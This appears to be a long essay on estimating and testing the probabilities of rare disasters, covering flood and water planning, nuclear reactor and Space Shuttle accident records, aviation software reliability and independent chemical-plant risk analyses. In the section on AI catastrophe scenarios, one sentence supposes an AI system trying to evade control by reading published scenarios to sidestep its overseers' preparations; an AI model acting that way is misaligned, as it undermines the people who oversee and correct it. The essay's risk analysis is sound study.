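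In *Ensuring Robust Flood Risk Management in Ho Chi Minh City*, Lempert, Kalra and colleagues (2013) applied the method to one of the city's canal districts. The city was building drains, canals and dikes to a plan based on best estimates from the late 1990s, but those estimates were out of date. Rainfall events of more than 100 mm had become three times as frequent, a much greater increase than planners had expected, and people had moved into low-lying areas.

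The analysts took the city's existing drainage model and added estimates of how many people and how much property a flood would affect. They varied nine uncertain factors, including rainfall, the level of the Saigon River and the city's population, which ranged from 7.4 million to 19.1 million. For each combination, they asked whether flood risk would be higher or lower than it had been before the new works.

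The analysts found that the new drains and dikes would keep the risk below that level if three-hour rainstorms intensified by no more than about 6% and the river rose by less than 45 cm. Scientific evidence suggested that both limits might be exceeded by mid-century. Raising buildings, moving people out of the lowest areas and letting more rain soak into the ground would raise the limits to about 35% and 100 cm. The analysts saw little evidence that both of these higher limits would be exceeded by then. Population growth mattered less than rainfall and the river level.

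An official can use this result without accepting anyone's probability for the climate of 2050. She only needs to judge whether a 6% increase in rainfall is likely enough to worry about. Lempert and colleagues did not assign a probability to each future, but they still needed probabilities within each run, because they measured risk as the expected number of people affected each year, which depends on how often storms occur.

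The same approach would work for a reactor. For the plant with two backup generators, engineers could report that total loss of power would happen less than once in 200,000 years as long as no more than about 4% of generator failures have a shared cause. They could report this without knowing the true share, and a critic who thinks it is 10% could see that the plant would miss the target.

Critics of the method say it still relies on judgement, because somebody has to choose which futures to test. In Ho Chi Minh City, the analysts tested river rises of 30 cm to 100 cm, so the 100 cm limit for the fuller plan is the highest rise they tested. City officials and workshop participants also chose recent flood risk as the standard for success, and a stricter standard would have given tighter limits.

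The choice of range matters even more if someone counts the failures. Suppose analysts vary only rainfall, testing increases spread evenly from 0% to 60%. A plan that fails above 6% will fail in nine-tenths of the runs. If they test only up to 12%, the same plan will fail in half. A newspaper could easily misreport either share as the probability of failure.

Lempert and colleagues reply, fairly, that widening the tested range doesn't move the limits themselves, provided the range includes them. People can usually agree to test a 30% increase in rainfall even if they disagree about how likely it is. Searching thousands of runs also leaves an author less room to pick convenient cases than writing two or three scenarios by hand. But it can't correct the model, and a flood that nobody thought to include would be missing from every run.

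The method could also save money. Lima, a desert city of almost 10 million people, had a $2.3 billion plan for twelve water projects and was considering two more for $400 million. *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) tested the projects against many combinations of river flow and demand, without giving any combination a probability. It found that the projects could not guarantee enough water in every future, so the city would also have to manage demand. But the city did not need all of them, and could save a quarter of the investment, or more than $600 million. The study recommended building the projects that would be useful in any future and postponing others until measurements of demand and river flow showed a need for them. A later study, *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019), used related methods to test the water company's drought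 plan.

### Scenarios first, prices afterwards

Water engineers know what a flood is, but people may not have thought of the worst accidents advanced AI could cause, and nobody can put a probability or a range on an event they haven't imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify more of these accidents. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost.

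Proponents of scenarios cite the precedent of an exercise that the US Treasury runs for insurers that cover terrorism. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. No such attack has ever happened, but the Treasury gives the wind speed and the neighbourhoods under the plume and asks each insurer what it would lose.

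For AI, Carpenter and colleagues would repeat the following steps:

1. A team writes a catastrophe as a chain of events. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway.
2. Underwriters estimate its yearly probability and its cost.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for accidents that have really happened.
4. The organisers add the estimates together and publish them with the story.
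5. The team writes another story.

If the underwriters estimate that a scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion, it adds $20 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who studies only past accidents might have a 1 in 10 chance of thinking of that scenario, so on average she would miss $18 million of that amount. The published sum still leaves out losses from scenarios nobody has imagined, which Carpenter and colleagues do not claim to have estimated.

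Scenario writers and underwriters work separately because writers have an incentive to make a catastrophe vivid and may get carried away. Underwriters who played no part in inventing a scenario are freer to say that it is nearly impossible. Regardless of the probabilities, the chain of events in a scenario also shows where someone could intervene, for instance by watching for AI users who ask for cheap poisons.

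This proposal has a mathematical model behind it, but nobody has tried it yet. In the model, more stories improve the estimates largely because the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If the underwriters instead gave the $20 billion catastrophe an annual probability of 1 in 100 when the true figure was 1 in 1,000, they would overstate the expected loss by $180 million a year. An analyst who had never heard of the catastrophe would understate it by only $20 million. Carpenter and colleagues consider that underwriters might be over-anxious, and rely on the underwriters' independence and experience to prevent this. They also acknowledge that an imagined catastrophe offers no "reality check".

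The Treasury's exercise is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the Treasury mainly asks insurers for their losses from the attack, not for its probability. Losses are easier to estimate because an insurer knows which buildings in Atlanta it covers, but has no comparable records on how often terrorists set off radioactive bombs.

Another problem is that adding detail to a scenario lowers its probability. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a radioactive bomb in one of 50 American cities, and all cities and days are equally likely, the chance of a bomb in Atlanta on a particular day is about 1 in 18 million. The underwriters have to know whether they are pricing that exact scenario or the whole class of attacks it represents. If it represents a class, the organisers must also make sure that no other scenario covers the same attacks, to avoid counting them twice.

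Carpenter and colleagues worry that terrorists could learn from published stories, and that an AI system trying to evade control could use them to avoid whatever its overseers had prepared for, so they suggest keeping some of the stories private. The public would then have to accept a number without being able to read how it was derived, which is close to the AEC's starting point in 1957.

### The probability behind a choice

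Critics of ranges return to the argument that every safety decision implies a probability. A plant owner who reads "1% to 20%" still has to choose, so they would publish the probability that her choice implies.

If she follows the worst-case rule, the critics have a point. Every option that leaves some risk does worst if the probability is 20%, so the rule always leads to the same choice as a point estimate of 20%. But if she decides to halve the risk, her choice is consistent with any probability between 8% and 16%, so it narrows the range without reducing it to a single number.

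Some sets of choices don't fit any single probability. Suppose a cautious person can win $100 by betting either that Lohn's die will land on a star or that a coin will land heads. The chance of a star could be as low as 1/6, so she bets on the coin. If the die bet is on a blank instead, the chance could be as low as 2/6, so she bets on the coin again. With a single probability, she would have to think a star and a blank were each less likely than 1/2, which is impossible because one of them must come up.

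Her caution can cost her money. If someone offers her the bet on a star for $40, she refuses because its expected value could be as low as $17. If they then offer her the bet on a blank for $40, she refuses again because its expected value could be as low as $33. Buying both would have cost $80 and paid $100 for certain. She could avoid the mistake by considering the two offers together, but regulators and companies often have to decide one at a time.

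Lima's planners partly avoided the problem by postponing the choice. In Ho Chi Minh City, too, a plan that added some measures at once and others only if needed was almost as robust as doing everything immediately, and might cost less. Officials following such a plan need to measure the river, which is much easier than estimating probabilities for its height in 2050. The approach works because rivers and cities change slowly enough for people to react, so it offers much less protection against a disaster that arrives without warning.

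## Whether accident records can test a published number

People can in principle check a published failure probability by counting failures as they happen, just as officials in Ho Chi Minh City can measure the river every year and change their plans if it rises faster than expected. But for rare disasters, the evidence builds up very slowly.

Suppose a machine has run n times without failing. If its true chance of failing is p each time, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p that would give the clean record a chance below 5%. Setting

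(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 runs without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 100.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted in its 1975 summary of the Reactor Safety Study that reactors of the kind studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the 3/n rule, that record supported a melt rate no higher than 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 1 in 20,000, which is 300 times lower, and all of that difference came from event trees and fault trees. The industry would need 60,000 reactor-years without a melt to support 1 in 20,000 by counting alone. Today's roughly 440 reactors would take about 136 years to run that long.

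Some systems are supposed to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets that standard would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. A thousand copies running at once would still need about 340 years. If one of them failed, the testers would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

Failures are much more informative than successes. If a manufacturer claims that a machine fails once in a million uses, and the claim is true, the chance of a failure within the first 100 uses is only 1 in 10,000. An early failure can therefore quickly show that a published rate is far too low, but confirming that the true rate is as low as published can take centuries.

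### Counting reactor accidents

According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*, civil reactors have now run for around 20,000 reactor-years. If the 1975 estimate applied to all of them, the expected number of core melts would be one. When accidents happen independently and the expected number is m, the chance of exactly k of them is

e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

With m = 1, there is a 37% chance of no melts, a 37% chance of one and an 18% chance of two, which leaves 8% for three or more.

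The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade association, lists only three major accidents in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so five cores melted in total. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) adds two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, which makes six accidents or eight damaged cores. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any damage to a reactor core and counts ten accidents, with Fukushima as one.

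The table also tests 1 in 4,000, the high end of the study's own range.

| What people count | Number | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 20,000 | Chance at 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | 3 | 8% | 88% |
| Cores that melted in them | 5 | 0.4% | 56% |
| Accidents on Raju's list | 6 | 0.06% | 38% |
| Damaged cores on Raju's list | 8 | 0.001% | 13% |
| All accidents with core damage | 10 | 0.00001% | 3% |

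Counting major accidents leaves 1 in 20,000 barely defensible, but counting cores rules it out. The high end of the range, 1 in 4,000, fits every count except perhaps the last, but an operator quoting the study would probably not have chosen that figure.

Raju argues for counting the Fukushima reactors separately because each also contributes its own operating years to the total. That makes sense for estimating how many cores melt per reactor-year. But the percentages in the table assume independent events, and one tsunami led to all three meltdowns. It is therefore fairer to test the 1975 figure by counting Fukushima once, for a total of three rather than five, or six rather than eight.

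The longer lists also include events outside the study's scope. The study estimated the chance of a whole core melting, and a large American reactor holds about 100 tons of uranium. At Saint-Laurent, only 50 kg of fuel melted in 1969 and a single channel of fuel in 1980. Those reactors were also gas-cooled, and the study covered only the two American types of water-cooled reactor. Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike either type. Fukushima's reactors are harder to exclude because they were American-designed boiling-water reactors, one of the two types the study covered.

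The American record alone is too short to decide much. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the NRC, count one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year were correct, there would have been a 17% chance of at least one accident in that time. From the same record, they are 90% sure that the true rate is between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year, and the 1975 estimate is well inside that range.

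The study's team warned against multiplying the figure by the number of reactors that might be running in 2000, because it expected newer reactors to be safer. So testing the estimate against 20,000 reactor-years worldwide goes beyond what the team claimed. But if newer reactors had been safer, the expected number of melts would be below one, and three would be even more surprising.

### Statisticians on both sides

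Siu and colleagues collected several of the many estimates published after Fukushima. These range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, although they are all based on much the same history. The highest comes from Thomas Cochran, who looked only at boiling-water reactors with two particular types of containment. Three of those had melted in 1,900 reactor-years, all at Fukushima. Before Fukushima, the British engineers' institution IMechE had already estimated about one meltdown in 4,600 reactor-years by counting Windscale, a military reactor that caught fire in 1957, along with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

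Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and warned that more than one could happen somewhere in the world within ten years. With about 440 reactors running, their rate implies 1.2 melts in a decade. The decade ended in March 2026 without one. The chance of that was 30% at their rate and 80% at the 1975 rate. A decade without a melt therefore favours the lower rate by less than three to one, which would hardly change the mind of anyone with good reasons for believing the higher one.

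They also found few or no signs that the industry had learned from its accidents, depending on which database they used. Researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich, who studied more than 200 accidents of all sizes, reached a more favourable conclusion. ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* reports that they found accidents had become substantially less frequent, but that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima was still more likely than not once or twice a century. Smaller accidents are common enough to show a trend, but there have been so few meltdowns that even a large fall in their rate would be hard to detect.

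Raju tested the much lower figures that companies give for newer designs. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its EPR reactor at 1 in 1.4 million per year, and Westinghouse put that of its AP1000 at 1 in 2 million. Raju started by treating all accident rates as equally likely, then updated on the accident record up to 2012. Even counting Fukushima as a single accident, he found a chance of about three in a quintillion that the true rate was as low as Areva's figure. When he allowed for safety improving over time, the chance rose to 1 in 100 billion. He concluded that the record is overwhelming evidence of serious flaws in probabilistic risk assessment.

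His second calculation assumes that safety has improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors. If reactors today had the accident rate Areva claims, the first ones would have had a rate of no more than 1 in 28,000, and the whole history of nuclear power should have produced about 0.13 accidents. The list has six, so this cap on improvement nearly guarantees the result. The calculation shows that the average reactor is not as safe as Areva says the EPR is, but Areva's claim was about one new design.

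A fairer test of the method would use its estimates for the reactors that were running. Siu and colleagues report that estimates from detailed studies of American plants in the mid-1990s averaged roughly 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is two, with a 32% chance of three or more. On the industry's count of three accidents, the record is therefore consistent with those estimates.

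Raju has a stronger case when he doubts that anyone can know a figure like 1 in 1.4 million. If ten EPRs ran for ten years each without an accident, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 1 in 33 per reactor-year. He makes a similar point about India, where reactors have run for too short a time to support strong conclusions about future accidents.

### Whether reactors are alike enough to count together

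Siu and colleagues object that all the worldwide estimates are calculated as if all reactors were the same. PRA estimates of core damage frequency differ by a factor of about 20 among American boiling-water reactors alone. Plants have also changed, partly in response to accidents. When a member of the public asked for a worldwide accident rate in the licence renewal of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, NRC staff refused for these reasons.

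The objection is reasonable, but if the industry excludes foreign accidents as evidence about an American estimate, it must also exclude foreign reactor-years without accidents. That leaves the American record of one melt in 3,840 reactor-years. Anyone can also find a difference between plants after an accident. The sociologist John Downer argues in "Disowning Fukushima" (2014) that defenders of nuclear risk assessment did this after Fukushima, by treating the disaster as a problem with a particular plant or country that had little bearing on estimates elsewhere.

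Even a good match between an estimate and later evidence can be misleading. Recent PRAs of American plants put the average frequency of core damage at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the same as the 1975 study's estimate. Siu and colleagues call this largely a coincidence, because the 1975 study had no core-damage figures for earthquakes, fires and floods. An estimate that leaves out important hazards can still be close to the right total if it overstates others.

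With no accidents at all, the result depends heavily on the analyst's starting beliefs, as it did for the two analysts with 1,000 clean reactor-years. No American reactor has had a release of radioactivity large and early enough to threaten the lives of neighbours before they could leave. For a record of 3,840 reactor-years, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year. Siu and colleagues combine the same record with prior beliefs and get an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 and a lower limit of 1 in 500 million. Their upper limit is nearly eight times lower than the 3/n limit because of those beliefs.

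Analysts can get more evidence by counting near misses. Suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years there are ten incidents that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a core melt, and one that had a 1 in 10 chance. The expected number of core melts is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, so the estimated rate is about 1 in 9,000 per reactor-year, even though no core has melted. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) built a model that combines near misses with the accident record. They treated the Reactor Safety Study's figure as one expert's opinion and weighed it along with its critics' doubts.

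Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, used near misses to estimate core damage frequency, mainly for Western reactors. They think PRA is weakest at estimating absolute overall risk and works best alongside such statistics. Near misses happen often enough to reveal a trend within a few years. But someone still has to estimate each incident's chance of becoming a disaster, say 1 in 10, and usually does so with the same event trees that PRA uses. If the trees leave out a path, incidents along that path will look harmless.

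### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle gives a cleaner test because everyone agrees on what counts as a flight and what counts as losing a Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of *Challenger* in January 1986, and he wrote an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

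The higher estimates were based partly on flight records. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a mature design might achieve 1 in 50, and special care with parts and inspection might bring this down to 1 in 100. The managers replied that a crewed vehicle was different from the older rockets, much as the NRC says American reactors are different from foreign ones.

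Before *Challenger*, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the 3/n rule, that record ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 8, at 95% confidence. Engineers had put the rate at about 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. The record had a 79% chance of occurring at the engineers' rate and an almost 100% chance at the managers', so it gave little reason to prefer either estimate. The loss on the 25th flight was a thousand times more likely at the engineers' rate than at the managers'.

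NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights before the programme ended in 2011. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, but about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000. The record therefore clearly favours the first estimate. It can't show whether the true risk was 1 in 50 or 1 in 100, but that matters less when the other estimate was 1 in 100,000.

An average over 135 flights also hides changes in the vehicle and in how NASA used it. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts recalculated the risk of past flights using what they had learned since. They put it at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. If 1 in 10 is right, the Shuttle had an 8% chance of getting through its first 24 flights, and even the engineers were too optimistic. But the analysts already knew how *Challenger* and *Columbia*, the second Shuttle lost, had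 failed, so the accidents aren't an independent check on their figures.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators ask for probabilities that are far lower than any of these. Under American and European rules, a failure that could bring down a large airliner should have an average chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. Regulators derived this from the accident record of earlier airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million hours. About a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or 1 in 10 million hours. Assuming that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind, each one's share is

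1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion.

Airlines could check the figure of 1 in 10 million by flying 30 million hours without such an accident. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would reach that total in ten years. But the billion-hour standard applies to each failure separately, and a manufacturer has to meet it before the aircraft carries passengers.

For mechanical parts, engineers can install a spare and multiply the two failure probabilities, as with the two generators. That doesn't work for two identical copies of a program, because both contain the same mistakes. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that experiments could not show that flight software was reliable enough. Testing would take far too long, and extrapolating from how quickly programmers were finding bugs could not establish the low failure rates required.

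Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write different versions of a program, so that if one failed, another could still work. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. To meet the standard of one failure in a billion hours, no more than 1 in 10,000 of those failures may affect both versions at once. If 1% of failures are shared, the pair fails once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. They pointed out that measuring how often versions fail together takes as long as testing the finished system.

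Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, put the difficulty in terms of what a tester should believe. If a program has run for T hours without failing, and the tester had no strong opinion beforehand, the chance that it will run for another t hours is about

T / (T + t).

A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has about an even chance of running for another year without failing. To be 99% sure that it will survive the next 1,000 hours, a tester would need to have seen 99,000 hours without a failure. She could claim a rate of one failure in a billion hours after a short test only if she had been nearly convinced of that rate before the test. Some of that confidence might be justified, for example by a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

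Modern airliners are nonetheless extremely reliable. Downer accepts in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that tests and calculations can't establish such low failure rates in advance. He argues that airliners became this reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for millions of hours, and investigators study each crash so that engineers can fix the cause. On this view, people can trust a new airliner mainly because it closely resembles an old one. Downer doubts that the nuclear industry can do the same, because it has fewer reactors, they vary more, and nobody would accept learning from a series of meltdowns.

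Defenders of the billion-hour standard can reply that it forces designers to look for single faults that could destroy an aircraft and to add backups, and that it was never meant as a forecast. American regulators use PRA in a similar way, to find weak points. Airliners have also changed more than Downer's account might suggest, with computers replacing mechanical controls and composites replacing metal in wings. Manufacturers had first tried both on military aircraft or less critical parts, which supports Downer, but someone still had to judge that this experience would carry over.

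That judgement can go wrong even when the change is modest. The Boeing 737 had been flying for half a century when two of the new MAX version crashed within five months. The old version's good record was evidence about the new one only for the parts that had stayed the same. Since a manufacturer decides what to change and how to describe it, outsiders need enough detail about the design to judge how much of the old record still applies.

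### Deciding in advance what would count

The 3/n rule shows how long a record each claim would need, if there were no failures and the design stayed the same:

| Claim | Record needed | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle: 1 loss in 100 flights | 300 flights | 67 years at the Shuttle's average pace |
| Reactors: 1 melt in 20,000 reactor-years | 60,000 reactor-years | 136 years with 440 reactors |
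| EPR: 1 case of core damage in 1.4 million reactor-years | 4.2 million reactor-years | 9,600 years with 440 EPRs |
| One airliner fault: 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 200 years with 5,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |

Real industries can reach only the first two, and NASA retired the Shuttle long before it could have flown 300 times. For the others, a publisher can at least make the number easy to refute by stating which systems it covers, what kind of failure would count, and how many failures would lead the publisher to withdraw it.

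Suppose the nuclear industry had published a probability of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year for all commercial power reactors, and had agreed to count only separate accidents that melt a large part of a core. If that figure were right, the chance of four or more such accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 2%, so a fourth would be good grounds for dropping it. The industry's own list already has three. Because the figure covered all commercial power reactors, nobody could argue after a fourth accident that it shouldn't count because of the reactor's age or country.

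An agreement like this works only for failures that leave people alive to count them.

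## Whether independent analysts and experts reach the same number

A publisher can check a failure probability without waiting for accidents by asking several teams to assess the same plant separately and comparing their answers. Agreement doesn't prove the teams right, because they may all have made the same mistake. If they disagree, some of them must be wrong, and the size of the gap sets a minimum for the error. For example, if two estimates of the same frequency differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

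### Seven teams and one ammonia store

European researchers compared independent analyses of chemical hazards between 1988 and 1990, and again from 1998 to 2001 in a project called ASSURANCE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the second exercise, in which seven teams from government, industry and research assessed the same ammonia store. The store had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, visited the site together and could question its staff.

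Six teams calculated probabilities, and they disagreed most about the arm that connects a truck to the store during unloading. One team expected it to break or come loose once every 270 years, and another once every 6.7 million years.

Some of the disagreement arose because the teams answered different questions. For one 10-inch pipe, they considered lengths from 10 to 900 metres. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was always in use. The teams also used different databases of equipment failures, or took different numbers from the same database, and some forgot to include the valves.

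The coordinators then fixed the facts, such as 10 metres of pipe and ten truck deliveries a year, and the teams recalculated. This table shows how many times larger the highest estimate was than the lowest:

| Accident | First attempt | With the same facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
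| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

In Lauridsen and colleagues' results, estimates for four accidents still differ by more than a factor of 100, although the paper describes the remaining spread as mostly a factor of 10 to 100, with the truck's unloading arm as the one exception. For the truck's tank, the disagreement grew. Agreeing on the question removed most of the spread for pipes.

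The high estimate for the truck's arm came from a team that considered four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the arm badly. The team had failure data only for the first, and its guesses for the other three made up most of the total. Without this team, the spread falls from 14,000 to 40. Lauridsen and colleagues call its estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and it may be, but a driver can break an unloading arm by pulling away too early. The five teams that roughly agreed may have done so because they all relied on data that covered too few causes.

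Two teams gave the same failure rate for the ship's unloading arm, 4.8 in 10,000 a year. Both had multiplied a failure rate of 6 in 100,000 per ship by eight ships a year. Their agreement mainly shows that they started from the same rate, though a reader who saw only the two answers might take one as confirmation of the other.

### What the teams agreed on

The six teams agreed much more on how to rank the accidents by frequency than on the frequencies themselves, which supports the American regulators' view that rankings are more trustworthy than totals. Four of the six thought the ship's unloading arm was most likely to fail, and all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank least likely.

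The seventh team disagreed almost completely with the other six. It counted how many independent things would have to go wrong instead of calculating probabilities. It ranked the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely. Its method treated strong and weak safeguards as equal, which is a fair reason to prefer the other six. But the agreement among those six was also fragile. When the teams recalculated with the same facts, one moved the truck's tank from last place to fourth of eleven.

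The teams also disagreed about the consequences of accidents. Their estimates of the distance at which gas from a burst pressurised tank could kill 1% of people in unfavourable weather ranged from 570 metres to 3,800 metres. For a burst tank on a ship, the estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because nobody knew how much of the ammonia would dissolve in the water. Experts also interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed the whole tank vanished at once, others assumed its steel wall broke while the concrete wall around it held, and one team assumed 40% of the roof gave way.

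A town planner could still have used some of the results. Dutch rules for new plants use the distance at which a person living nearby would face a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. Five teams' estimates of the average distance ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, only a factor of two, although their estimates for individual accidents differed far more. Every team that calculated the risk to the surrounding population found it well above the Dutch limit, though the organisers had made that population unrealistically dense. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, compared with a limit of 10.

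The planner could not have learned from one team's uncertainty range how far apart the teams were. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread of the teams' central estimates. Even an honestly estimated range around one published number can therefore be too narrow, because it leaves out what another competent team would have done differently.

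### An animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

Congress created a similar test by making the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimate the same risk twice. DHS wanted to build a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to study dangerous animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads quickly among cattle. Before releasing construction money, Congress asked for a risk assessment and an independent review of it.

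DHS concluded in 2010 that the laboratory would bring "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the virus arriving some other way. The National Research Council's reviewers pointed out in *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) that DHS had never estimated that other risk or added up its own figures over the laboratory's lifetime. The reviewers added them up and found a nearly 70% chance over 50 years that an escape would infect animals outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion, according to the National Academies. They thought the true risk could well be higher.

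Congress told DHS to redo its assessment. In 2012, DHS estimated the chance of a release at 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 a year. Its earlier estimate works out at about 1 in 42 a year, so the estimated yearly risk fell by a factor of roughly 1,100 in two years, before the building existed.

Architects had finished 65% of the design by then. In its *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), the National Research Council judged the design sound and said that it "may explain some of the risk reduction". But the updated assessment did not clearly take the design into account. For example, the design included a structure strengthened against tornadoes, while the assessment assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the virus available for release.

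Assumptions about workers' behavior had changed more visibly. About half of the original 70% came from workers carrying the virus out in their airways after handling infected animals without a mask. The new assessment assumed they would always wear one. Even if masks eliminated this route, the probability would still be roughly 35%, about 300 times the new figure.

The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012) examined a sample of the other inputs. DHS's analysts had assumed a concentration of virus at least 100 times too low for the most common laboratory procedure, growing virus in cell cultures. For masks, they took a failure rate of about 25% from a study of badly fitting masks, then cut it to 2.5% because the laboratory would require a good fit. They also assumed, with little explanation, that the laboratory's staff would make several times fewer mistakes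 than similar workers elsewhere.

The effects of such choices multiply, so an analyst who is too optimistic by a factor of ten in three places gets a result 1,000 times too low, which is nearly the whole difference between the two estimates.

The errors went in both directions. DHS now considered earthquakes and tornadoes about 20 times as likely to release the virus as ordinary operations. That would mean that the whole staff, handling animals, samples and waste, would let the virus out only about once in a million years, which the reviewers didn't believe. They also thought the analysts had overestimated the earthquake hazard, perhaps by a factor of 20, by using the wrong kind of ground shaking for a low building. One part of the 2010 assessment may also have overestimated the risk, since other foot-and-mouth laboratories had decided that masks were unnecessary. Their animal keepers shower,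 change clothes and go into uninfected rooms the next day without passing on the virus.

Nobody can divide the fall exactly between design and assumptions, because the reviewers often could not reproduce DHS's results. But DHS attributed so little of the fall to the new design that assumptions probably account for most of it. The ranking also changed, from human error at the top in 2010 to earthquakes and tornadoes in 2012. The reviewers preferred the second assessment's methods but still called it an insufficient basis for judging the risk.

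We can't yet tell from the laboratory's record which estimate was closer. Builders finished it in 2022 for $1.25 billion, but the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) found that it was operating only at the two lowest of four safety levels and was not registered to work with the most dangerous agents. An outside review in 2023 found no major exceptions in the design or construction, but listed 5 failures, 117 inconclusive findings and 57 missing items in the tests and paperwork meant to show that the building works. Both risk assessments estimated the risk from a laboratory that performs as planned.

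### Asking experts for numbers

Analysts who have no failure data often turn to experts, as the ammonia team did informally when it guessed how often trucks move too early. NUREG-1150, the American study of five reactors, used a structured version called expert elicitation. The organisers first define the quantity so precisely that an all-knowing person could give the answer without asking what they meant. They usually ask for a low and a high value before a central one, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. They then have to combine the experts' answers.

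The NUREG-1150 team gave all its experts equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do better on a test. He asks each expert "seed" questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

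Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer fall below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and middle values, nine between the middle and highest values, and one above the highest. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match this pattern as poorly or worse by chance. He multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't do well by always giving very wide ones. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

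A simplified version shows how much difference this can make. Two experts answer ten seed questions with 90% ranges. The first misses once, as expected, and the second misses four times. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 65% chance of missing at least once but only a 1.3% chance of missing at least four times. If their ranges are equally narrow, the weights are in the ratio 65 to 1.3, or 98% and 2%. Suppose they are the two experts from the containment example, with the first at 1% and the second at 50%. Instead of the equal-weight average of 25.5%, weighting by the test gives

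(0.98 × 1%) + (0.02 × 50%) = about 2%.

If the second expert had been the one who did well, the answer would have been about 49%.

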